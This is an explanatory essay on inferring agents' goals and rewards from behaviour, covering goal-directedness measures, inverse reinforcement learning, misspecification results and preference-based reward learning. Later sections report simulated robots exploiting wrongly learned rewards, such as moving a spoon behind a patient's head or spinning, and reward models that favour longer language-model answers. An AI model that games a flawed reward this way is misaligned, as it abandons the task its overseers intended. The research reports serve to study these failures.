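People are far from optimal, but this alone doesn't rule out attributing goals to them. Kosoy's definition compares an agent only with policies that do at least as well, so a mediocre chess player can have the goal of winning if playing even that well requires a complex policy. The telos margin is stricter because it requires a utility function that makes the person's behavior exactly optimal. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* therefore places humans between the paperclip AI and the calculator. It suggests that the simplest utility function for a person may not be much simpler than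 a list of evolved habits.

Kosoy's rule can still give the wrong goal when an agent makes mistakes. Suppose Carla, a club chess player, wants to win but has a habit of bringing her queen out too early. Her play takes 200 bits to describe, including 30 for this habit. A program without the habit could play more crudely in other ways, saving another 20 bits, and still win as often as she does, so the shortest program that does as well takes 150 bits. If the goal of winning takes 50 bits to describe, its score is 2¹⁰⁰.

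Suppose that Carla also enjoys bringing her queen out early. This goal takes 80 bits to describe. Only a program that shares her habit and otherwise plays as well as she does can match her, and such a program takes the full 200 bits. The score is 2¹²⁰, about a million times higher. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that doing well on a utility function is stronger evidence of a goal when few policies do well on it. Few policies combine Carla's results with her habit. The 30 bits that describe the habit cancel out because they appear in both the goal and the policy. The remaining 20 bits reflect how much the mistake hurts her play, so a more harmful habit would look even more like a taste.

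If the simplest program that won as often as Carla took 180 bits instead of 150, the sensible goal, wanting to win, would score 2¹³⁰ and beat the alternative. But an observer can't tell which case applies without knowing the complexities to within a few dozen bits, and nobody knows them that precisely for any real person.

Kosoy rejects the objection that her approach can't apply to people because people don't have utility functions. She argues that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have values, at least approximately. She compares this with the sun's center of mass. It isn't clear which particles belong to the sun, so its center of mass has no exact definition, but astronomers can still use it. This is a reasonable defense of attributing some goal to Carla, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether that goal includes the early queen.

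Kosoy also notes a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the inferred goal to help the agent. An observer can presumably infer the goal exactly only when the agent's score is extremely high, and such an agent already acts so well that nobody could improve on it. For less capable agents, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skillfully. She proposes giving the helper an advantage, such as faster computers. A helper with that advantage could find much better moves for Carla, but if it had mistaken her habit of bringing her queen out early for a preference, it would keep doing the same.

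## Does limiting what utility may depend on solve the problem?

A complexity penalty lets a goal depend on any fact, but counts against more complex goals. An observer can instead decide beforehand which facts a goal may depend on, and ignore every utility function that depends on anything else. If the agent's own actions aren't among the allowed facts, the policy-copying reward is ruled out. Whether this approach works depends on which facts the observer allows.

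### Value only at the end

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small theorem about one such limit. In their model, each action leads to a known next state, and utility depends only on the state at some final time. Some policies are then optimal only for a utility function that values every final state equally.

Suppose a building has a front door and a side door. A visitor can reach room A or room B from either door, and only the room they end up in matters. V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two rooms.

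| Policy | What must be true for it to be optimal | Can the rooms differ in value? |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | V(A) ≥ V(B) | yes |
| Always go to B | V(B) ≥ V(A) | yes |
| A from the front door, B from the side door | V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(B) ≥ V(A) | no |
| B from the front door, A from the side door | V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(A) ≥ V(B) | no |

A visitor whose choice depends on the door acts optimally only if the rooms are equally good. But then every policy is optimal, so the utility function doesn't explain the visitor's choice.

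Rewards along the way remove this restriction. Suppose room A is straight ahead from the front door and room B is straight ahead from the side door. Even if A is worth 2 more than B, a reward of 3 for walking straight ahead makes it best to choose A from the front door and B from the side door. An observer who can freely choose the earlier rewards can make any policy optimal by making those rewards large enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

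On longer journeys, the value of an intermediate state is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If a policy chooses X over Y from one place and Y over X from another, X and Y must be equally good, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. A policy fails the test exactly when equalities like this link all the final states. If the equalities leave separate groups, the observer can rank the groups so that the policy is optimal.

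Wentworth and Lorell offer the theorem as a reply to the objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. They argue that coherence concerns utility over something specific, and that it is most informative about choices made long before the outcome that matters. They compare this with electric fields. Someone who can put charges anywhere can create any field, but a field in empty space has to obey strict laws.

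Even so, the theorem can allow a lot of strange behavior. Suppose a connecting door lets the visitor move between the rooms or stay put at each of ten steps. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, and half of them are optimal for some unequal values because only the last step matters. A visitor who prefers room A loses nothing by pacing back and forth for nine steps before ending there. The theorem excludes more policies when early choices are hard to reverse.

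### How much detail belongs in a state?

The theorem also assumes that different routes can lead to the same final state. If the description of room A includes which door the visitor used, there are four final states instead of two. Each route then ends in a different state, so all four policies in the table are optimal for some unequal values.

One reader of the theorem argued that, as far as we know, the laws of physics never erase information, so every difference in the past leaves some trace in the future. A preference never to use one's little finger is therefore equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. The reader considered this a technicality, since nobody could measure such a trace. Wentworth replied that the theorem applies only to agents that observe the complete state, and no real agent can observe every molecule.

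Rohin Shah doubts that limiting utility to states of the world is enough, unless the descriptions of those states are coarse enough to include only features people care about. Someone still has to choose those features, for example by leaving out the traveler's sunburn. Broome would call that choice a judgment about what it is reasonable to want.

The limit can also be too strict. Suppose Ann wants her choice of drink to count. One morning she asks for coffee and her friend makes it. Her friend may have been listening, or may make coffee whatever she asks for. The same events happen in both cases, so a utility function over states or histories gives them the same value. But Ann prefers the first case, because her friend would have made tea if she had asked for it.

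### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the observer chooses which facts a goal may concern, called target variables. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) then measures how well goals about those variables predict the agent's behavior. This follows Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior.

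A goal by itself doesn't say how competently the agent pursues it. MEG therefore considers every level of success that an agent could have, from the worst to the best. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few assumptions as possible. In a Markov decision process, these are the Boltzmann-rational policies, with every possible rate of mistakes. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

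MEG = max over these policies π_U of the sum over decisions of E[ln π_U(a|s) − ln(1/k)].

Here k is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what π does. The score measures, in nats, how much better the best of these policies predicts each action than a random guess. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end with equal probability. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8, so the score is

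0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The score measures the evidence for the cheese explanation over random movement. If the first mouse reaches the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, those trials are about 47 times as probable under the cheese explanation as under random movement. For a mouse that reaches it in all 20 trials, the factor is about a million.

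MEG excludes the constant reward by giving it a score of 0, because an agent that doesn't care about the outcome has no reason to prefer any action, so its behavior can only be guessed at random. The score is also 0 for any goal that the agent can't affect. But MEG doesn't separate a goal from its opposite. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because the score depends only on how predictable its behavior is given the cheese. One could make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance, but this assumes, as Kosoy's rule does, that agents usually beat chance.

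### The cliff experiments

The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* used CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step there is a 30 percent chance that the wind blows it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

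In one experiment, the goal was one to four squares long, and the agent followed the best policy for each length. The experimenters calculated the agent's MEG score for the true reward. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares with the highest score. These scores are totals over all the agent's decisions, so they can be far above 0.69.

| Length of the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
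|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal got longer, because more policies do well when the goal is easier to reach. The network's score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. An observer who trusted the higher score would have concluded that the agent didn't care about the other goal squares. With a goal of one square, the network scored lower than the true reward. The network's search can get stuck, so its scores are only lower limits.

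The other experiment made the agent choose a random action some of the time.

| Share of random actions | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fell toward zero as the agent became more random, as they should. But when only a tenth of the actions were random, the network's utility function scored about eleven times as high as the true reward. This is probably because the agent made serious mistakes as often as minor ones, whereas MEG assumes serious mistakes are rarer. A utility function that penalizes falling off the cliff less would fit the mistakes better. Letting utility depend only on the agent's square on the grid kept the network from copying the agent's actions, but its utility function could still fit mistakes as if they were preferences.

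### Goals close to the action

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility may depend on the agent's actions. The policy-copying reward makes the agent's policy the only optimal one. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the goal of producing its own text therefore wouldn't reveal much. This reward has to depend on the situation as well as the action. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time, so a simple preference for going left wouldn't help predict which way it turns.

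The copying reward is the extreme case of a general pattern. Suppose the agent's actions affect some outcome T only through an earlier event S. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that the agent's score for goals about S is then at least as high as its score for goals about T. For example, if someone's work affects their family only through the money it earns, their work scores at least as high for goals about money as for goals about the family. Moving the target variables closer to the action in this way therefore never lowers the score, which reaches its maximum when the target is the action itself. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, by contrast, is informative because it keeps value far away from the action.

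### Even days and odd days

Keeping actions off the list of variables that utility may depend on doesn't exclude calendar preferences. Suppose a mouse goes left on even days and right on odd days, wherever the cheese is. It finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for any utility function over getting cheese. Now let utility depend on the mouse's position and the day, with a value of 1 for being on the left on even days or on the right on odd days, and 0 otherwise. This utility function predicts every move, so the mouse scores 0.69.

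| Mouse | Utility over getting cheese | Utility over position and day | Utility over position, day and where the cheese is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Left on even days, right on odd days | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is the same in every column, so the choice of variables determines whether the calendar mouse looks aimless or perfectly goal-directed.

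MEG requires a goal to involve something the agent can affect, but this doesn't exclude the day, which the mouse can't influence, because the mouse's position already meets the requirement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows other facts as well, with good reason, because some agents follow instructions. Suppose a mouse is trained to go left when someone rings a high bell and right when they ring a low one. To see that this mouse is obedient, an observer has to let its goal depend on the bell, which it can't influence either. The calculation is the same if we replace "high bell" with "even day".

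The observer might not notice the two explanations. If the cheese happens to be on the left on even days and on the right on odd days, the calendar mouse finds it every time and scores 0.69 in all three columns. Moving the cheese would then show which fact the mouse responds to, as the coin tosses did for Ann.

### Who chooses the variables?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the related problem of how detailed a goal should be. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Each added detail creates a different goal, and there is no general way to decide where to stop. The paper concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that attempts to measure it only show how well a chosen model fits a system.

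In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that an observer must first make several choices, which they call arbitrary: where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. Without some rule about which goals are meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C would count as having the goal of doing so.

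"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some choices predict behavior better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest comparing them by how well they predict. But good predictions don't solve the problem of contrived goals. The day best predicts what the calendar mouse will do, but the observer still has to decide whether an even day could be a mouse's reason for going left.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this decision by fixing the task. It compares how well an agent does with how well it could have done by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full effort and 0 means random performance. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. Unlike MEG, this measure separates a lack of skill from a lack of effort. Like other measures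 with a fixed goal, it can't infer an unknown goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* directly tests whether certain facts affect an agent's behavior. A language model had to navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change the model's performance, so it evidently did not favor particular directions or corners.

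An unnecessary key did change the model's behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. An observer who lets utility depend only on reaching the goal will call these moves mistakes, but if utility may also depend on the key, they look like a weak preference for keys. The experimenters could call the key a distraction because they had set the task themselves.

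### Rewards that depend only on the state

IRL researchers often assume that the reward depends on the agent's state and not on its action. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often choose such rewards because they tend to carry over well to new environments. The assumption has a consequence that an observer can test. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a state-only reward, any two actions a and b in the same state satisfy

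ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = β × (average value of the next state after a − average value of the next state after b).

Two actions with the same effects must therefore be equally likely. This excludes the policy-copying reward, which can be higher for one of two actions even when both have the same effects.

Ben drinks coffee on a quarter of his mornings and sleeps badly after each one. For him, the assumption even determines the reward up to a constant. Suppose his state records only whether he woke up tired or rested. The left side of the equation is −1.1, his log odds of choosing coffee over tea, and β is 0.9, so his reward for waking up tired must be 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2, lower than his reward for waking up rested. The assumption rules out the potential shaping that made his tastes ambiguous, because that shaping would have to change the reward for coffee and the reward for tea by different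 amounts.

But if Ben likes coffee by 0.7 and dislikes being tired by 2, this unique answer is wrong. It implies that he doesn't care how his drinks taste, so it predicts that he will drink the harmless coffee on half of his mornings, when he would actually drink it on 67 percent. The observer would discover the mistake only if somebody offered Ben that coffee.

Ann's case is worse, because what she drinks in the morning doesn't affect how she will sleep. If her states are only "rested" and "tired", a state-only reward predicts that she will choose between tea and coffee at random. The assumption therefore rules out the sensible explanation of why she drinks tea after good nights and coffee after bad ones, along with the contrived explanations. The observer could fix this by adding the drink in her hand to the state, but then a reward that depends on the drink and the night before can copy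 her policy again. Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the assumption excludes contrived rewards only if the states leave out the right facts.

### Few changes and few ingredients

Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards may change over time. This increases the ambiguity because each step has its own reward function. They try two ways of narrowing down the possible reward functions.

One approach is to look for a reward that fits the policy while changing as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backward from the last step, keeping the same reward for as long as it can explain the behavior, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. By this standard, a constant taste for tea needs no changes, while "tea except on the 3rd and 7th" needs four in Ann's eight mornings, because her taste has to switch to coffee and back twice.

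The method was tested in a grid of 25 squares, with runs of 50 steps and rewards that changed five times. The table gives averages over ten randomly generated cases. Agreement is 1 if the method finds exactly the right periods and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Data | Changes found | Agreement with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| The exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 million runs | 5.0 | 1.00 |
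| 1 million runs | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 runs | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With less data, the method missed real changes but never reported too many. That is a sensible way to fail if the goal is to avoid contrived preferences. But nobody can watch a person go through the same 50 steps 200,000 times, so the method would miss most real changes in people's tastes.

The number of changes also depends on whether the observer includes a fact in the state. Ann's taste doesn't change over time under the sleep explanation, because her sleep is part of the state. A man who ignores pain on Tuesdays has a reward that changes about 104 times a year if the state leaves out the day of the week, but stays constant if the state includes it.

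The other approach assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted mixture of the same few ingredients, such as being at home and being near water. The weights may vary from step to step, and neither they nor the ingredients are known in advance. Shehab and colleagues put each step's rewards in a column of a matrix and look for a matrix with the lowest rank, which is the number of ingredients needed to build every column. Minimizing the rank directly is very hard, so they minimize a related quantity, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

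Limiting the rank does not exclude Ann's calendar preference. If tea is worth ½ and coffee −½ on most days, with the signs reversed on the 3rd and the 7th, then each day's reward is the same function multiplied by 1 or −1. The rank is therefore 1, as it would be if she always preferred tea. A low rank limits the variety of things someone can care about, but still allows their preferences to change every day.

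The method did well when its assumption was true. Shehab and colleagues learned the rewards of an agent that cared about a home square and a water square to varying degrees. They then used those rewards to predict the agent's behavior in two new grids, one with extra barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. They compared these predictions with those from a standard method that assumes a constant reward, and with those from reusing the agent's old policy. Scores closer to zero are better.

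| Prediction based on | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| The low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| The agent's old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| A constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

In both grids, the constant reward predicted the agent's behavior less well than imitating its old policy did, even though the standard method had information on which squares mattered to the agent. The agent's priorities changed over time, so a rule against changing rewards excluded its true reward.

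Even the successful method doesn't identify the ingredients, because many sets of ingredients generate the same rewards, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same position on a map. Shehab and colleagues compared their results with the truth by lining up the recovered ingredients with the home and water squares, which they knew because they had designed the agent. Someone studying a real person would have to guess what to line them up with.

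## What do reward-learning experiments show?

Engineers infer rewards from behavior despite this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travelers' preferences between routes. The resulting reward function has 360 million parameters, and using it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. An algorithm that returns a single reward function needs a rule for choosing among all those that fit the behavior, and that rule determines which contrived rewards it can return.

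### How working methods choose a reward

Ng and Russell's wide-margin method also penalizes large rewards. It maximizes

Σₛ (value of the observed action − value of the best alternative) − λ Σₛ |r(s)|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and no reward may exceed a fixed limit. A state therefore gets a reward only if each point of it adds more than λ to the margins, which removes rewards that make no difference to the agent's choices. The assumption is that few states matter to the agent. But the penalty depends on the size of the rewards, not on how arbitrary their pattern is. Suppose every combination of a date and a drink is a separate state for Ann. A constant taste for tea over eight mornings takes eight rewards of 1, and so does "tea except on the 3rd and 7th", so the penalty is 8λ in both cases.

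Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir developed a Bayesian version in 2007. It starts with a prior over reward functions, assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and samples reward functions in proportion to their probability given the behavior. They showed that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which gives each reward a density proportional to e^(−λ|r(s)|). The logarithm of this density is the penalty above. A prior that penalized day-to-day changes in taste would count against Ann's calendar explanation, but also against coffee on her father's birthday.

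Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that margin methods require the demonstrator to beat every alternative, but people make mistakes and care about things that nobody recorded. Their maximum entropy method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features from a given list. It finds the most random policy that collects each feature as often, on average, as the demonstrator did. It does this by raising a feature's weight when the demonstrator collects more of it than the model does, and lowering the weight when the demonstrator collects less.

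Suppose the only feature in Ann's case is drinking coffee. She drank it on two of eight mornings, so the method gives coffee a weight of −ln 3, or about −1.1, which corresponds to the explanation that she prefers tea and sometimes slips. If we add a second feature, "coffee after a bad night", the method produces the sleep explanation. If the second feature is instead "coffee on the 3rd or the 7th", it produces the calendar explanation, which fits her choices just as well. The method excludes every reward that depends on a feature missing from the list of features, but it does not exclude a contrived feature that is on the list. With a good list, the method can work very well. Ziebart and colleagues used it to correctly predict nearly 80 percent of the Pittsburgh taxi routes they had kept out of the training data.

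Neural networks can learn their own features, so nobody has to list them by hand. But a large enough network can also represent the policy-copying reward. Engineers usually restrain networks with regularization, such as a penalty on large internal weights or a rule that stops training before the fit is perfect. These measures favor functions that the network can learn easily, which makes a reward with a long list of exceptions less likely, but they don't specify which facts a reward may depend on.

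One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), can even end with a constant reward. It trains a policy together with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. The best possible discriminator outputs

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a)),

where d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the policy take action a in state s. The policy's reward is the logarithm of D. Once the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, D is ½ everywhere, so every action earns ln ½.

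Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues that shows why this matters. Fu and colleagues used GAIL to train a simulated four-legged ant to walk, then disabled two of its legs, and the ant failed completely. Their method, adversarial IRL, uses one network for the reward and another to absorb potential shaping. With the reward learned by this method, the ant could develop a new crawling gait. Fu and colleagues proved that adversarial IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if actions have deterministic results and the reward depends only on the state. The second assumption excludes the policy-copying reward, but it can also exclude sensible tastes, as it did for Ann.

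Rewards that depend on actions need a normalization like the one economists use. For example, Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting a story to 0 when they used adversarial IRL in 2026 to study readers of serialized fiction.

### Alice and the donut store

These methods also assume a planner, usually an optimal or Boltzmann-rational one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies agents whose mistakes are more systematic. These agents multiply the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. If k is 1 and a step is a day, the agent prefers $100 now, valued at 100, to $110 tomorrow, valued at 55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, valued at 3.44, to $100 in 30 days, valued at 3.23, so an agent that plans to wait for the larger sum will change its mind when the 30th day comes.

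A simulated agent, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Made-up numbers show how this can happen when k is 1.

| | Donut store | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on arrival | 6 | 2 |
| Utility one step later | −4 | 6 |
| Discounted value from the start, 4 and 6 steps away | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Discounted value at the donut store's door, 0 and 2 steps away | 4.00 | 2.17 |

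Alice prefers the café when she sets out, but she chooses donuts when she reaches the door of the donut store. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

A model that assumes optimal choice has trouble explaining Alice's route because another branch of the donut store was closer to where she started. The route was a mistake whether she wanted the café or donuts. To make it optimal, the observer has to suppose that she prefers one branch to an identical one, or that she likes walking past the first branch. Either preference could be real, but the observer's only reason to suppose it is that it fits the route.

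Evans and colleagues avoided gerrymandered preferences by considering several kinds of planner at once. In one test, an agent chose donuts twice and the café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting implied a preference for donuts and could account for the trip to the café only as a random error.

Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is also compatible with an even split. Another group of 120 people, who had already seen the agent go to the café twice, gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. People who knew nothing about the agent's past, and so lacked evidence for this bias, were more likely to mention false beliefs or unusual tastes. One of them suggested that he "might also enjoy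 the second donut shop more than the first".

### Learning the planner from data

An observer that allows for human biases can still infer a badly mistaken goal if it considers the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

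In one experiment, researchers tried to learn the planner from data instead of guessing it. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward. One demonstrator was optimal. Five had biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were versions of these that also made Boltzmann-style random mistakes. The learning system was a neural network designed to do approximate planning, and it received 8,000 demonstrations.

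The table gives the share of the maximum possible reward that someone would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward. The first column averages over all twelve demonstrators.

| Method | All twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal except for random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
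| Planner learned first, from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning instead of a network, with biases ignored | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with extra information or assumptions. In the third row, the experimenters revealed the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the fourth, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, which builds in the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Without that assumption, the inferred reward was almost useless. Every version also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks and that rewards depend only on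 the square.

For all six demonstrators without random mistakes, exact planning that ignored their biases produced better rewards than either learned planner, both of which were approximate. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least with the networks of the time, the harm from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

People may also change how they plan as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual fixed planner with a person who starts out badly but improves. Either the person's average regret approaches zero, or their policy approaches the Boltzmann-rational one. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring this person's rewards and shows that other guarantees are impossible. The observer still has to assume that the person is improving, and in which of these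 two ways.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors still allow correct inference under the standard planning models. An observer who assumes optimal choice has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann assumption is safer. If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the observer will infer a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. But for that reward to rank all the other policies correctly too, the observer can be wrong only about the agent's overall rate of mistakes.

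None of the standard planners tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a small error of this kind can have a very large effect, though they had initially supposed the effect would be small. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If any reward function is allowed, then however small the error in the discount factor, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one.

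Ben's true discount factor is 0.9, and he drinks coffee on a quarter of his mornings, which corresponds to a net loss of 1.1 per coffee. An observer who thinks his discount factor is 0.89 could infer that coffee has a reward of −179.1 for him and waking up tired a reward of +200. These rewards fit his behavior, since −179.1 + 0.89 × 200 = −1.1. With the correct discount factor, however, they give a net gain, −179.1 + 0.9 × 200 = +0.9. Anyone who combined the inferred rewards with the correct factor would predict coffee on 71 percent of mornings and would serve him coffee instead of tea.

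A slippery floor can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for going diagonally. An observer can't tell the two rewards apart on this floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes straight, the first reward encourages going right and the second discourages it.

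These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the allowed rewards could exclude what they call "gerrymandered counter-examples". A penalty on large numbers would do this for Ben, because the gerrymandered explanation uses 179.1 and 200, while the sensible one uses 0.7 and 2. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

Restricting the size of rewards doesn't prevent every error. Someone who barely prefers tea behaves almost identically to someone who barely prefers coffee, so a tiny error in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preference. This can happen even when rewards are required to be large, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect choices. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every planner in which small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy.

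### A spoon behind the patient's head

A learned reward can depend on the wrong facts even when the planner is right. Researchers often learn rewards by showing someone two pieces of behavior and asking which is better. The usual model assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and values each piece by its total reward. Researchers then train a network to find the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

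In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They wrote the true reward for each task and used it to judge 52,326 comparisons. A network learned a reward from these judgments. They then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward and checked how often it succeeded at the real task.

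| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the robot's bad behavior scored higher under the learned reward than the behavior of a robot trained on the true reward, so difficulty in maximizing the learned reward doesn't fully explain the bad behavior.

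In the feeding task, the network had learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a short distance between them. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient from the front, where the signed difference and the distance agree. The difference became negative once the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot got an even higher reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. Like "green" and "grue", the two rewards agree on the observed cases and disagree elsewhere. A simplicity prior probably wouldn't have helped, because a signed difference is simpler to compute than a distance.

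The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster movement went with slightly higher rewards, so the network had learned a small positive weight for speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data, so speed outweighed everything else despite its small weight.

Tien and colleagues tried several changes to find out what made the problem worse.

- Removing nuisance features, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, because the position of the spoon really does matter there.
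- Random errors in the answers made the robots much worse, often without lowering the network's accuracy on new comparisons. One reward with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behavior than another with 98.5 percent.
- In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, hiding the food from the reward network reduced success from 97 to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food.
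- More data and a larger network did not solve the scratching task. Performance rose sharply when the experimenters added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

The first and last results support deciding beforehand which facts a reward may depend on. But the experimenters could choose good features because they had written the true rewards.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes this failure from a similar one, goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and some agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin, even though their reward was correct. Tien and colleagues' robots competently pursued a learned reward that was itself wrong.

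### Long answers and apologetic refusals

Developers of language models use comparisons in much the same way. People or other models compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. By 2024, researchers had found that reward models often gave longer answers higher scores, and that this made the trained language models wordy.

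Reward models still showed this correlation in 2026, even when their training was meant to remove it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between an answer's length and its reward ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Correcting the rewards did not lower it in any reported case, and in one it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A positive correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may also be better.

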